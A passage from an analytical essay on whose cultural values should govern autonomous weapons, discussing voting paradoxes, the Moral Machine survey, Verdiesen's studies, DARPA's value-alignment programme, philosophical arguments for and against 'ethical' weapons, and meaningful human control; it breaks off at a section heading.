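A programmer could break the circle by holding two votes and dropping the loser of the first, but whoever sets the order of the votes then chooses the outcome. If the first vote is between waiting and warning, waiting wins and then loses to firing. If the first vote is between warning and firing, the final winner is waiting, and if it is between firing and waiting, the final winner is warning.

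It would be worse to have the drone keep switching to whichever action a majority prefers to its current one. A drone that was waiting would immediately switch to firing, and one that was warning would switch to waiting and then to firing. In theory the drone could cycle through these actions forever, but it can't undo a shot, so the cycle would end once the person was dead.

If three groups chose their rankings at random, such a circle would appear in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. But if groups with settled views produce a circle, it will recur every time the drone meets the same kind of case. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always give a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how the voters rank those two, and avoid letting one voter dictate the result.

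The Borda count does not meet the third of those conditions. With three options, a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a last choice none. In the example above, every option gets three points, so the count ends in a tie. When the count does produce a winner, that winner can depend on which options are listed. Suppose three groups prefer firing to waiting and two prefer waiting, so firing wins. The designer then adds warning as a third option. The three groups rank the options fire, wait, warn, and the two rank them wait, warn, fire. Waiting now has seven points, firing six and warning two. Adding warning, which no group ranked first, has changed the drone's action from firing to waiting.

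In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), Ilse Verdiesen used a Borda count on a case much like the village road. Verdiesen, who works for the Dutch army, did this research at Delft University of Technology. In her scenario, an autonomous weapon protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs, and it detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. Fourteen experts on such weapons took part, and twelve gave usable answers. They included military personnel, researchers, policymakers and people from industry.

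The experts ranked five things the weapon could do, plus the answer that none of them was acceptable. Their first choice was for the weapon only to warn the soldiers. Two options in which it asks permission to attack came next, one of them after facial recognition had identified the people behind the rock with 99% confidence. The two options in which it attacks without asking followed, and "none of the options is acceptable" came last. The group then discussed the values involved and ranked the options again. The only change was that attacking automatically after the 99% identification moved ahead of attacking automatically without it.

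The twelve experts were chosen for their knowledge rather than their culture, so their views don't show what several cultures want. But their discussion exposed a problem for any vote among cultures, because a ranking reflects both a voter's values and their beliefs about the technology, and counting votes can't separate the two. For example, a computer vision expert thought 99% confidence was too uncertain, while military participants took the figure as a sign of greater reliability, though both sides may have cared equally about the people behind the rock.

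### Learning preferences from a survey

Engineers can train a model on people's judgements about particular cases instead of collecting rules, weights or rankings from each tradition. Any flaws in the cases or the judgements carry over to the model.

The largest collection of this kind concerns driverless cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe a website they opened in June 2016. Visitors decided whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Either choice killed between one and five characters and spared others. The site varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Each session presented thirteen dilemmas, and the site eventually offered them in ten languages. People in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

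The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, so people spared the young about three times out of four when choosing between the two.

To compare cultures, Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and scored each one on nine preferences. They rescaled the scores so that each preference counted equally, then grouped countries with similar scores. This produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

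The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a strong preference for sparing women and fit people. People from individualistic cultures, which stress the value of each person, were more inclined to save the larger number. All three clusters had a similar preference for sparing people who were crossing legally.

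These clusters are poor substitutes for ethical traditions. The Eastern cluster includes both Saudi Arabia and Japan, but a Muslim jurist and a Confucian scholar would defend their answers quite differently, and would disagree about many moral questions that driverless cars don't raise. In the data, people in different places answered identical questions differently, mostly because they held the same preference more or less strongly.

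Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is a weakness. People chose to visit the site, so the sample doesn't represent their countries and probably over-represents internet users interested in driverless cars. They reply that the results fit earlier research on culture. For example, the more a country's culture resembles that of the United States, the more its answers resemble American ones. This makes it less likely that the national differences are noise, but it doesn't show that the visitors were typical of their countries.

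In 2020, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray raised a more damaging objection, which was that visitors to the Moral Machine had to save one group or the other and couldn't ask the car to ignore who the people were. When they offered that option, most people chose to have the car ignore features such as sex and social status. A German government commission had also rejected choosing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues themselves say that policymakers need not follow the public on this.

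It is also hard to derive value weights from such data, because the experiment mainly measures how many people favor each option, whereas $k$ depends on how strongly they favor it. If everybody thought a child's life very slightly more important than an old man's, they would save the child 100% of the time. So even if people save the young three times out of four, it doesn't follow that they consider a child three times as valuable as an old man.

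### From car crashes to war

The village road scenario differs from the Moral Machine in more important ways than the type of vehicle. Visitors to the Moral Machine site knew with complete certainty who was a child, who was a doctor and who would die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. In the drone scenario, most of the problem is uncertainty about who the person is. The drone can also wait, and perhaps nobody will die, whereas the car had to kill somebody.

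"The Moral Machine Experiment" surveyed people about whom a self-driving car should spare, and none of the choices involved an enemy. In a survey about war, people would have to choose between their own soldiers and strangers, or between strangers and people who had bombed their town. Ukrainians and Russians might agree completely about when a car should spare a pet and still give opposite answers about whether a weapon should strike a lorry near Zaporizhzhia. Their answers would then reflect which side they are on as much as which culture they come from.

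Awad and colleagues also have a commercial reason to care about public opinion. People won't buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they dislike how the cars behave. Villagers don't buy the drones that fly over them, so an army has no commercial reason to consider their preferences.

### A Moral Machine for weapons

Verdiesen worked with the computer scientists Virginia Dignum and Iyad Rahwan, a member of the Moral Machine team, on requirements for a similar website about weapons. She considered the debate about autonomous weapons dominated by Western viewpoints and hoped that data from several countries would reveal cultural differences. *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (Verdiesen, 2017) is the fullest account.

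Visitors would compare two pictures of a drone supporting a military convoy and pick the more acceptable one. Six things could vary:

- the drone is autonomous or has a human operator
- the convoy is in a desert or a village
- the bystanders are men, women or children
- there are between one and five of them
- the attack harms them or doesn't
- the drone defends the convoy only against a direct threat, or attacks vehicles on a target list even if they pose none

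There are 240 possible scenes. The two pictures in each comparison would differ in only one respect, so that researchers could tell what caused the choice. Researchers could test all 1,200 such pairs, which would be impossible with the original site's roughly 26 million dilemmas.

This caution limits what the site can measure. A visitor can choose between a human operator and an autonomous drone, or between one dead bystander and two, but never between an autonomous drone that kills one person and a human-operated drone that kills two. The answers therefore can't show how many lives people would give up to keep a human in control. Visitors also can't choose to hold fire, because both options are always attacks. The site could show that people dislike attacks in villages, but it couldn't supply the $k$ that the drone on the village road needs.

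After judging the scenes, visitors would see how their answers compared with other people's and could then judge again. The comparison might make them think harder, but it might also pull them towards the majority. If most visitors came from a few countries, that pull would obscure the cultural differences that Verdiesen wanted to find. Researchers could avoid this by analysing the first round separately.

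The original site let visitors invent their own dilemmas and share results on social media. Verdiesen rejected both features for a weapons study, partly because people might create scenes that single out groups such as Muslims or women. She wanted to start with a small, password-protected controlled experiment on a university-owned server and open it to the public later. Verdiesen (2018) adds in *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the study would need to run for at least a year.

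A password would prevent some abuse, but it would also exclude many of the people whose views are missing. A farmer in a war zone is unlikely to register with a Dutch or American university to answer questions about drones, and might have good reason not to.

### What Dutch defence staff and civilians thought

The surveys that people completed were much smaller and asked about attitudes. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports two of them. The first had 239 respondents from the Dutch Ministry of Defence (149 military and 90 civilian), all but 12 of them men. The second had 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

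All respondents read a scenario about a convoy near Mosul in Iraq. A car approaches at high speed, carrying four people and what look like large weapons, and a drone identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing all four people in the car and five children playing near the road. Some respondents read that a human operated the drone, others that it was autonomous, and a third group that the autonomous drone weighed the pros and cons before deciding. Respondents then rated statements from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement).

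Defence staff gave the human-operated drone an average of 36 for respecting human dignity, and the two autonomous versions 24 and 28. They also trusted the autonomous drone less (30, compared with 41 for the human-operated one) and worried about it more (around 70, compared with 53). Civilians were also more worried by the autonomous drone, but they trusted both kinds about equally and saw almost no difference in respect for dignity. Both groups supported the use of human-operated drones more than autonomous ones.

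The oddest difference between the groups was over blame. Defence staff blamed the human-operated drone more than the autonomous one, and the civilians did the opposite. The wording may explain some of this, because a soldier reading the statement "The drone is to blame for the action" could easily take a human-operated drone to include its pilot. Verdiesen and colleagues didn't test how people understood the questions.

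The study can't show whether soldiers and civilians have different values, because neither sample is representative and one was Dutch while the other was recruited through an international website. In the defence survey, 32 more people completed the autonomous version than the human-operated one. Verdiesen suspected that some people had expected questions about autonomous weapons and quit when they were asked about a human pilot, though a software fault could also explain the difference. Verdiesen and colleagues admit that the study takes a Western view and call for studies in other cultures.

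Defence staff judged an attack differently when a machine had made the decision, even though the attack and the deaths were identical in every version of the scenario. Scheutz and Malle designed an online experiment to compare how people judge a robot and a human who must decide whether to kill some people to save others. If people apply different standards to machines and humans, their judgments about what a soldier should do are the wrong data for training a drone. Designers would have to ask what a drone should do, and the answers might change as people got used to drones.

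### Learning values from text

Using existing text costs much less than running a survey. Companies have already trained language models on huge amounts of writing from many countries, so an engineer could describe the village road to a model and ask what the drone should do, or what it should do according to a particular tradition.

A language model's answer to a moral dilemma may depend on the language of the question. Zhijing Jin, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025). They wrote dilemmas based on the Moral Machine in more than 100 languages, gave them to 19 language models and compared the answers with the human data. The models' agreement with human preferences varied considerably between languages.

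A model's answers in Urdu do not necessarily reflect Pakistani values. If they differ from its answers in other languages, the cause might be Pakistani values in the training text, but it might also be a shortage of Urdu text, a poor translation, or the model's makers having corrected its behaviour mainly in English. Whatever the cause, allied forces that give a drone the same order in two languages could find that it fires in response to only one of them.

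Text also overrepresents people who write. A model trained on religious works would learn from both the Sri Lankan chronicle in which most enemy dead count for no more than animals and the discourse in which soldiers go to hell. Unless somebody labels one as more authoritative, the model's answer will depend partly on how often each appears and how the question is phrased.

### Matching an algorithm to one person

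DARPA's In the Moment programme avoids the problem of combining values by matching an algorithm to particular people. DARPA (2022) announced it for decisions that often have no single right answer, where two seasoned commanders may choose differently in the same situation. DARPA (2025) says the programme still focuses on decisions where experts disagree, not on training AI to do a task competently.

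The method has two main steps, which DARPA (2023) assigned to different contractors. One set of teams identifies and measures the attributes that shape a trusted person's decisions. The other builds algorithms that decide in line with those attributes. For instance, if two soldiers are wounded and there is only one unit of blood, one medic might give it to the soldier with the worse injury, while another gives it to the soldier more likely to live. An algorithm matched to either medic should choose as that medic would in new cases. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes scoring how well an algorithm matches a person, and treats trust as the willingness to delegate a decision to the algorithm.

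The programme deals with medicine and computer security, not weapons. It began with medical triage for small units and was due to move on to mass casualties. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes a second phase on cybersecurity instead. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware reports that its algorithms matched human decision-makers on several attributes and earned higher trust ratings than baseline models, though this is the company's account of its own work. McVay's slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, also list the finding that alignment predicts trust. In October 2025, the British defence laboratory Dstl ran trials with military medics to explore whether people delegate more readily to a person or system that shares their priorities.

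An army could use the same technique to store a profile for each culture it works with and load whichever one suits the operation. This would avoid voting circles, because the drone would follow only one ranking at a time. But In the Moment measures the trust of the person who hands over the decision, not of the people the decision affects. A commander who cares little about civilians would trust a drone with a low $k$, so a closer match to that commander's values would be worse for the farmer. Somebody would still have to choose whose profile to load over the village, and that would almost certainly be an officer of the army that owns the drone.

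## Arguments for and against encoding ethics in weapons

An army that loads a value profile into a drone assumes that some such profile should determine whether the drone fires. Philosophers disagree about that assumption, and better technology would end only part of the disagreement. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) borrows the ICRC's distinction between objections to the limits of the technology and ethical objections that hold whatever the technology can do. Engineers could address the objection that a drone confuses spades with rifles by building a better drone, but the objection that no machine should choose whom to kill would remain.

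### The case for ethical weapons

The boldest defence comes from Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*. They set aside whether anyone can build an ethical weapon and ask whether armies should use one if it existed. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Wars will continue, and states will build autonomous weapons for them.
2. Soldiers commit war crimes and shoot badly partly because they are frightened, angry or exhausted.
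3. A weapon that judged targets at least as well as a person, and always followed the law of war and its rules of engagement, would do less wrong.
4. Armies should fight with the means that do the least wrong.
5. So armies should replace soldiers with such weapons, and a treaty should ban any autonomous weapon that falls short.

Much of this builds on Arkin's comparison of robots with soldiers. Arkin wanted robots to work alongside soldiers, but Umbrello and colleagues want to take people off the battlefield.

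Umbrello and colleagues would program only the law of war and the rules of engagement into weapons, since philosophers cannot agree on an ethical theory. They cite a survey in which about 25% of philosophers were deontologists, 23% were consequentialists and 18% were virtue ethicists, who ask what a person of good character would do. A weapon is therefore "ethical" in their sense if it obeys the law and its orders.

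The argument for encoding ethics in weapons is strong if the weapon would kill fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers would. Suppose soldiers on 1,000 village roads would mistakenly kill forty farmers and an ethical drone would kill twenty. Farmers on those roads would presumably choose the drone, and a critic who still prefers the soldiers has to justify that to the families of the twenty additional farmers the soldiers would kill.

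The argument for encoding ethics in weapons is weak where it assumes that one weapon could do a soldier's whole job to the required ethical standard. Leveringhaus (2022) argues in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that autonomous weapons will not replace soldiers like for like, because machines cannot tell fighters from civilians. Soldiers would still do that work and make the same mistakes, and the weapons would add new ones. He also points out that a fully armed system can do far more damage than one soldier.

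Umbrello and colleagues could accept all this, since their conclusion is conditional. Taken literally, their argument would rule out the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, which apparently had no ethical programming. It does not justify an army using a worse weapon now because a better one may come later.

Critics also fear that cheap weapons which risk no soldiers would make wars more likely. Umbrello and colleagues reply, much less convincingly, that the threat of a retaliating swarm could deter attacks and might even replace nuclear weapons without the danger of a nuclear winter. But the swarm they imagine poisons streams and sets fire to farms. A weapon limited to what the law of war allows would do neither, so a state would need the weapons they want to ban to make this threat.

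Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, in the Dakota Digital Review, offers a more practical defence, using the example of the 2015 American air attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Howard argues that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired, because its software would have held the hospital's coordinates as a protected place.

This works only if somebody has loaded the coordinates. An American military inquiry found that the crew took off in a hurry without the information that identified the building as a hospital. A drone sent out in the same hurry might have lacked it too. But engineers could design a weapon to stay disarmed until somebody loads a current list of protected sites, which seems a better argument for Howard's view than the one he gives.

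Howard would regulate these weapons through Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. States would agree on what each type of weapon must recognise, then show in realistic tests that their weapons can do so, without revealing how the software works. A missile that targets tanks inside a marked area would have to tell tanks from cars. An autonomous sentry at a checkpoint or the drone on the village road would have to recognise much more. Each state would still certify its own weapons, and Howard takes seriously the complaint that existing reviews are sometimes perfunctory.

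### Moral judgement without rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think that philosophical arguments against autonomous weapons have often lacked substance, and they offer two of their own. One of them concerns codifiability, the idea that somebody could write morality down as rules which even a person with no moral sense could apply correctly:

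1. Deciding whether to kill someone in war requires moral judgement.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement, because every list of rules meets cases in which following it would be wrong.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. So a machine cannot make the moral judgements that killing in war requires.

People from rival schools of ethics can accept the claim about rules. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. Kantians also need judgement to work out what their principles require in a particular case.

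*The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Noto La Diega, 2018) describes a frightened mother running after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A machine might register only a person running towards two armed people. A programmer who hears about this case can add a rule for toy guns, but the next case will involve something that rule doesn't cover.

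The weakest premise is that machines can only follow rules. Howard agrees that no set of rules covers every contingency, so he proposes supplementing rules with learning. Designers would train a neural network on moral cases, somewhat as parents raise a child, until it developed habits of response that nobody had written down as rules.

Arkin objects that nobody could then predict the weapon's behaviour or get it to justify its actions. Howard replies that people are also unpredictable and that the reasons they give for their moral choices are mostly rationalisations after the fact, so he asks why we should demand more of robots.

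One concern is that an army can copy a robot along with its bad habits. The people around a soldier may notice his bad habit, and only he has it, but if a network develops the same habit, every drone that runs the software has it. Leveringhaus imagines a robot that learns to see children as threats after a child hits it with a rock during an occupation.

Suppose the man on the village road kneels beside the lorry and covers his head. If the drone's rules do not mention kneeling, the drone treats him as it did before. A trained network might associate the posture with fear and hold fire. It might also have learned from cases in which people crouching beside lorries were laying bombs, and treat him as a threat. A machine that learns can therefore do more than follow written rules, but this does not give anyone grounds to trust what it has learned.

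The codifiability objection is also much weaker where the weapon's task requires little judgement. A commander who sends an autonomous torpedo into an area that contains only enemy submarines has already made the judgement. A missile that aborts its attack when it detects a red cross applies one rule with very few exceptions.

### Acting for the right reasons

The other objection from Purves and colleagues would apply even to a drone that always reached the decision a wise soldier would reach:

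1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as the threat that the target poses.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it has no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything to count in favour of an action.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine choose whom to kill, even when a soldier could rightly have killed the same person.

Purves and colleagues support this by imagining a racist who joins the army to kill people of a certain race. He attacks only lawful targets, so he kills nobody whom a decent soldier would have spared, yet most people would not want him in the army. They also imagine a sociopath who fights lawfully but is unmoved by moral reasons. Some sociopaths will always get into an army, but a policy of recruiting them would be disturbing. Purves and colleagues think deploying autonomous weapons resembles such a policy.

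Umbrello and colleagues defend nearly the opposite view, taken from Joseph Nadeau's paper *Only Androids Can Be Ethical*. Nadeau argues that agents are responsible only if they act freely, and that an action is free only if it has a prior reason. He holds that people hardly ever act on prior reasons, since they mostly invent explanations afterwards, while a machine built on a neural network or a theorem-proving program always has a prior reason. He concludes that only machines can act ethically.

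The two sides mean different things by "reason". Nadeau means something in the program that leads to the action, and in that sense a washing machine has a reason to stop. Purves and colleagues mean a consideration that the agent recognises as favouring the action. Nadeau's conclusion would not follow even in his own sense, because he makes a prior reason necessary for freedom without showing that it is sufficient. His view that people cannot act on reasons also creates a problem for the weapon, because it implies that the engineers had no reason for choosing its rules.

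The right-reasons argument also rests on a weak premise, that the drone is the one who kills. A mortar shell has no reasons either, and nobody objects as long as the crew had good reasons for firing it. As in Wood's reply about distinction, the commander is the attacker, so the commander's reasons are the ones to examine.

Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon differs from an ordinary landmine because it chooses its victims. Their objection therefore applies to an "intelligent" landmine that attacks only lawful targets, but not to an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it. But they accept that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement, and that the objection could be outweighed if machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their argument is thus a reason against autonomous weapons in general, but does not rule them out in every case.

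If the man on the village road really is about to launch a rocket, and the commander sent the drone to stop rockets, it is hard to see how the drone's lack of reasons does the man any further wrong. The objection has more force if the commander ordered the drone only to look for suspicious people, because then nobody had a reason for killing this man in particular.

### Dignity and revulsion

In 2019, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus warns against relying on what he calls the "Yuck" factor, since people feel disgust at harmless things and none at some very harmful ones. But the revulsion may have a good reason behind it. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, was among those who looked for one in human dignity. The argument is usually something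 like this:

1. Even an enemy has dignity, so anyone who kills him must regard him as a human being whom they could decide to spare.
2. When a weapon selects its target, nobody regards that person in this way, because he is only sensor data that fit a profile.
3. So the killing violates his dignity, even if it is lawful.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argues that respect for enemies is part of the moral basis of the principle of distinction, and that using autonomous weapons fails to show it. He concedes that the theory behind this argument is weaker than some critics of these weapons have claimed, because if the robot is merely a means that soldiers use, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. He still thinks the theory is strong enough to support a ban. *Robots and Respect Revisited* extends the discussion from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations.

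If respect is a matter of convention, it may vary between cultures. People in one village might regard a death by drone as an insult to the whole family, while people in another might see no difference between a drone and a bomb. Conventions can also change as people get used to a weapon, so respect would be a weak basis for a permanent ban.

Leveringhaus disputes the claim that autonomous weapons are special. An artillery crew that fires a mortar at enemy positions may kill any of the soldiers there, or none, and may never learn who died. In 1999, NATO pilots over Kosovo released bombs from 15,000 feet at coordinates somebody had given them. Nobody regarded the victims as individuals in these cases either. A person also decides to program an autonomous weapon to attack enemy fighters, so the software selects only which of them to attack.

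In their response to *Robots and Respect*, Jenkins and Purves likewise call the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They add that if an army may send soldiers, and machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines seems compatible with respect for people. They had made the right-reasons objection a year earlier, so a philosopher can oppose autonomous weapons and still find the argument from respect unconvincing.

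The comparison with artillery works well for an attack on a trench. It works less well for the village road, where the drone classifies a particular man by the spade he is carrying and kills him because of that classification. In this respect the drone is more like a sniper, who looks at the man before firing, than a mortar, whose shells do not select individuals.

Leveringhaus argues that the chance for mercy is lost when no person is watching the target. Soldiers have often declined, out of pity or mercy, to shoot enemies they had a right to kill. Once an autonomous weapon is on its way, nobody can revise the decision. A soldier who sees an enemy fighter sit down to eat might hold fire and let him finish. A programmer could write a rule that spares people who are eating, or have the drone spare one fighter in ten at random, but neither would be an act of mercy.

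He does not think enemy fighters have a right to mercy, so saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of mercy. He concludes that autonomous weapons are currently reckless to use in most places, because nobody can predict their behavior well enough, but he does not find them uniquely repugnant. He also worries that, like landmines, they might stay dangerous after a war if nobody can switch them off.

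### Conscience as a selling point

Noto La Diega thinks that researchers and governments speak of an "artificial conscience" mostly to win acceptance for weapons that kill on their own, which people would otherwise oppose. In his view, no machine can have a conscience or comply with the law of war, so the phrase misleads the public into accepting weapons it should reject. He compares such a weapon to a Pirandello character, an old woman who wears heavy make-up to look young.

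His evidence for the motive is thin. Arkin did take money from the US Army, but he also published a list of what his design could not do. A bad motive also would not show that the software fails, just as a car's brakes may work even if the company advertises them purely to sell cars. Testers could check whether the software works as a conscience by running the same drone over the same roads with and without it. If the drone fires at just as many farmers with the software, it is wrong to call the software a conscience.

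The war in Ukraine also suggests that armies do not need the ruse. Russia sent drones that chose their own targets without claiming, as far as published accounts show, that the drones had any ethics. The marketing argument applies better to democracies in peacetime, where a government has to persuade voters to pay for the weapon.

Noto La Diega has several further arguments against building ethics into machines. The one he considers most important starts from the jurist Hans Kelsen's view that a law can be valid without being moral. He adds that design is the law of cyberspace and concludes that design and ethics should stay apart. This doesn't follow. Under Kelsen's theory, legislators can still pass a law because they think it is right, and an engineer can choose a design for the same reason.

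His point about democracy is much better. A small group of programmers chooses a machine's values where few people can see, whereas legislators usually choose values in public and can be voted out. This is worse for weapons because an army has good military reasons to hide how its drone decides. When the drone kills the farmer, the people it acts for may never learn that somebody set $k$ to 2.

### Ethics as an engineering problem

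In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that the damage starts earlier, in how people reason about these weapons. She sees responsibility as a relation between people who can hurt one another and have to answer for it. Engineers and some philosophers treat it as a function they can assign to whichever part of a system performs it best. She concludes that what they build is not responsibility, and that people who reason this way tend to forget the person who dies.

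Cappuccio and colleagues (2022) argue that only beings with a conscience can suffer trauma from an order to kill, and that reducing such trauma is an ethical imperative. They conclude that armies should replace soldiers with autonomous weapons. The farmer is in neither premise. The same reasoning would favour recruiting sociopaths, which Purves and colleagues expect most people to find disturbing. Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a commander could let a machine choose whom to kill, which would spare the commander's conscience without hurting the machine.

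Schwarz also discusses Eric Riesen, who argues that commanders should not expose soldiers to lethal, psychological or moral risks that achieve nothing. His argument extends a principle that Strawser, one of the critics above, proposed in 2010 for remotely piloted drones. Riesen counts responsibility for killing as one of the moral risks, so he sees an advantage in removing it from soldiers.

To deal with mistakes, Riesen borrows the idea of a tolerance level from Simpson and Müller. Engineers accept that some parts will fail, and a regulator decides what proportion may do so. Simpson and Müller argue that some malfunctions in a robot's use of lethal force could be permissible in the same way. On the village road, a regulator might allow one mistaken killing in every thousand flights. If the drone stays within that limit and kills the farmer, Riesen accepts that nobody may be to blame, because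 he thinks the benefits outweigh this.

Many people will find that hard to accept, but a tolerance level does not have to remove responsibility, because the regulator who chose one in a thousand can answer for that choice. Leveringhaus makes a similar point about commanders, who know that an autonomous weapon may do something unforeseen and decide to take that risk with other people's lives.

Schwarz's argument is weakest where it generalizes from these examples to all engineering. An engineer can make a missile break off its attack when it detects a red cross without thinking that this relieves anyone of responsibility, and the patients are safer. Schwarz gives an army little help in choosing between a missile with that feature and one without it. Her criticism does apply to an officer who picks $k = 2$ from a menu without thinking about the farmers who will die because of it. She uses the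 term "agency laundering" for inserting technology into a decision in a way that obscures who is responsible.

### Whose values

One objection applies even if encoding some values is acceptable. Noto La Diega argues that designers who choose one set of values and ship it around the world inside a machine are acting like imperialists. He asks whether a team of white American Christian men would choose values that black Arab Muslim women could accept.

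Noto La Diega's own solution is customised ethics, in which a machine learns its values from its owner. He thinks this would answer most of his objections for civil and commercial machines, though not his view that ethics is essentially human. Customised ethics makes the most sense when the owner is also the person the machine affects. For example, a care robot in Riyadh can learn how the man it washes wants to be touched. The approach makes less sense for a car that may hit a pedestrian, and Noto La Diega says it fails in war because nobody knows whose values the weapon should learn. He sees no way to decide who should choose the values that determine whether to attack 14 al-Qaeda leaders if the attack would kill 600 civilians.

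There are at least four candidates, and the village road example shows how differently they would work. In the earlier calculation, the man had a 71% chance of being a fighter, and the drone fired if $k$ was below 2.5.

If the weapon uses the attacker's values, a defence ministry sets $k$ at 2 and the drone fires. This is the most likely arrangement in practice, and it is at least clear which government can answer for the result. But the side that gains from the attack also decides how much the farmer's life counts.

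**The target's values.** The villagers would probably set $k$ far higher, and the drone would hold fire. This seems fair unless the target's values are worse than the attacker's. If an enemy army shoots its prisoners, a drone programmed with that army's values could shoot the army's soldiers after they surrendered. Using the target's values is also difficult in practice, because the drone hasn't identified the man as a farmer or a fighter, let alone established what he believes.

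A drone that had learned its values from its crew would behave differently depending on who was on duty. If it kept learning from a crew that had just lost a comrade, it could come to imitate their anger, although a lack of anger was supposed to be one of its advantages.

Averaging people's values or putting them to a vote produces arbitrary results when groups disagree, but states have already negotiated one set of rules for war. Howard points out that Saudi and American hospitals might want robots with different manners, while both countries have accepted the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. For example, under the law of war, a 29% chance that a man is a civilian is reason enough to treat him as one, so a drone following that law would hold fire.

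The law is the best of these answers, though governments wrote it without consulting the villagers. Judged by the law, a weapon with adjustable values looks dangerous.

### A legal minimum

One argument for having weapons apply only the shared law of war is that this law protects people partly by imposing the same duties on both sides, whatever each believes about its cause. A soldier can surrender to an enemy whose religion he knows nothing about, because the enemy's duty to spare him does not depend on it. If each army's weapons followed its own culture's rules, soldiers would be less sure of that protection. Any government could defend an atrocity as an expression of its traditions, and its enemy would have less reason to obey the law.

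That conclusion is too strong. If the drone had to obey both the law and a culture's own prohibitions, as in the earlier method of combining lists, those prohibitions could rule out lawful attacks but never permit unlawful ones. Armies already do something similar when their rules of engagement are stricter than the law.

In the village road case, the extra rules may change nothing, because the legal presumption of civilian status already requires the drone to hold fire. They matter if the man is sitting beside his lorry and is certainly a fighter. The law then permits the attack, but Manu's list protects someone who sits down. An army could add that rule to its drones without weakening the duties it shares with its enemy.

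The legal minimum is easy to program only where the law is precise. The proportionality rule forbids "excessive" harm, and armies with very different values can each claim that their reading is the lawful one. An army could write a low value for civilian lives into its definition of a lawful attack, making a cultural judgment look like a legal one. To prevent this, states would have to agree on much more exact limits, which they have not managed to do for human commanders.

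Extra restraint can also be unfair. Suppose a drone must be 95% certain that most people are lawful targets before it attacks them, but 99% certain for members of its makers' religion. If 95% is enough to overcome the legal presumption that a person is a civilian, the higher threshold only prevents attacks, but it makes some people's lives count for more than others'. The law of war forbids armies to apply its protections differently according to religion, so any extra restraint a culture adds would have to protect everyone equally.

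The restraint may also put other people in danger. If the drone spares the seated fighter, he may later launch rockets at a town. An army can reasonably ask its own soldiers to accept more danger for a rule they believe in, but it is harder to ask that of the townspeople, who may not share the belief.

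## Human control, design and treaty talks as ways to include diverse values

Values can influence a weapon without being written into its software. A person can keep the decision to fire, the people affected can help decide what an army builds, and states can agree on a law for everyone. In practice, these methods mostly give influence to officers, engineers and diplomats, and much less to the people affected, such as a farmer on a village road.

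### An agreed phrase without an agreed meaning

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It refers to the demand that people understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be responsible for it. Roff and Moyes (2021) treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the idea together, including how far away a person may be in distance or time. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the requirement "little more than an empty box". They note that in 2018 the UN expert group had agreed only that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force.

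The strictest interpretation of human control, shared by the IEEE's weapons committee, is that a person must control each attack on people. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy has no such rule. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends a looser interpretation, in which people can establish control beforehand by setting a weapon's parameters and limiting where they use it. Deveraux (2026) takes a similar approach in a monograph for the US military, which proposes rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

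In the village road case, the strict interpretation forbids the drone to fire because jamming has cut the link. Under the loose interpretation, the commander may have had enough control over the attack by choosing the road, the hour and the value weight $k$. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment to human control and disagree about whether the attack that killed the farmer violated it.

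### Who decides and who answers for it

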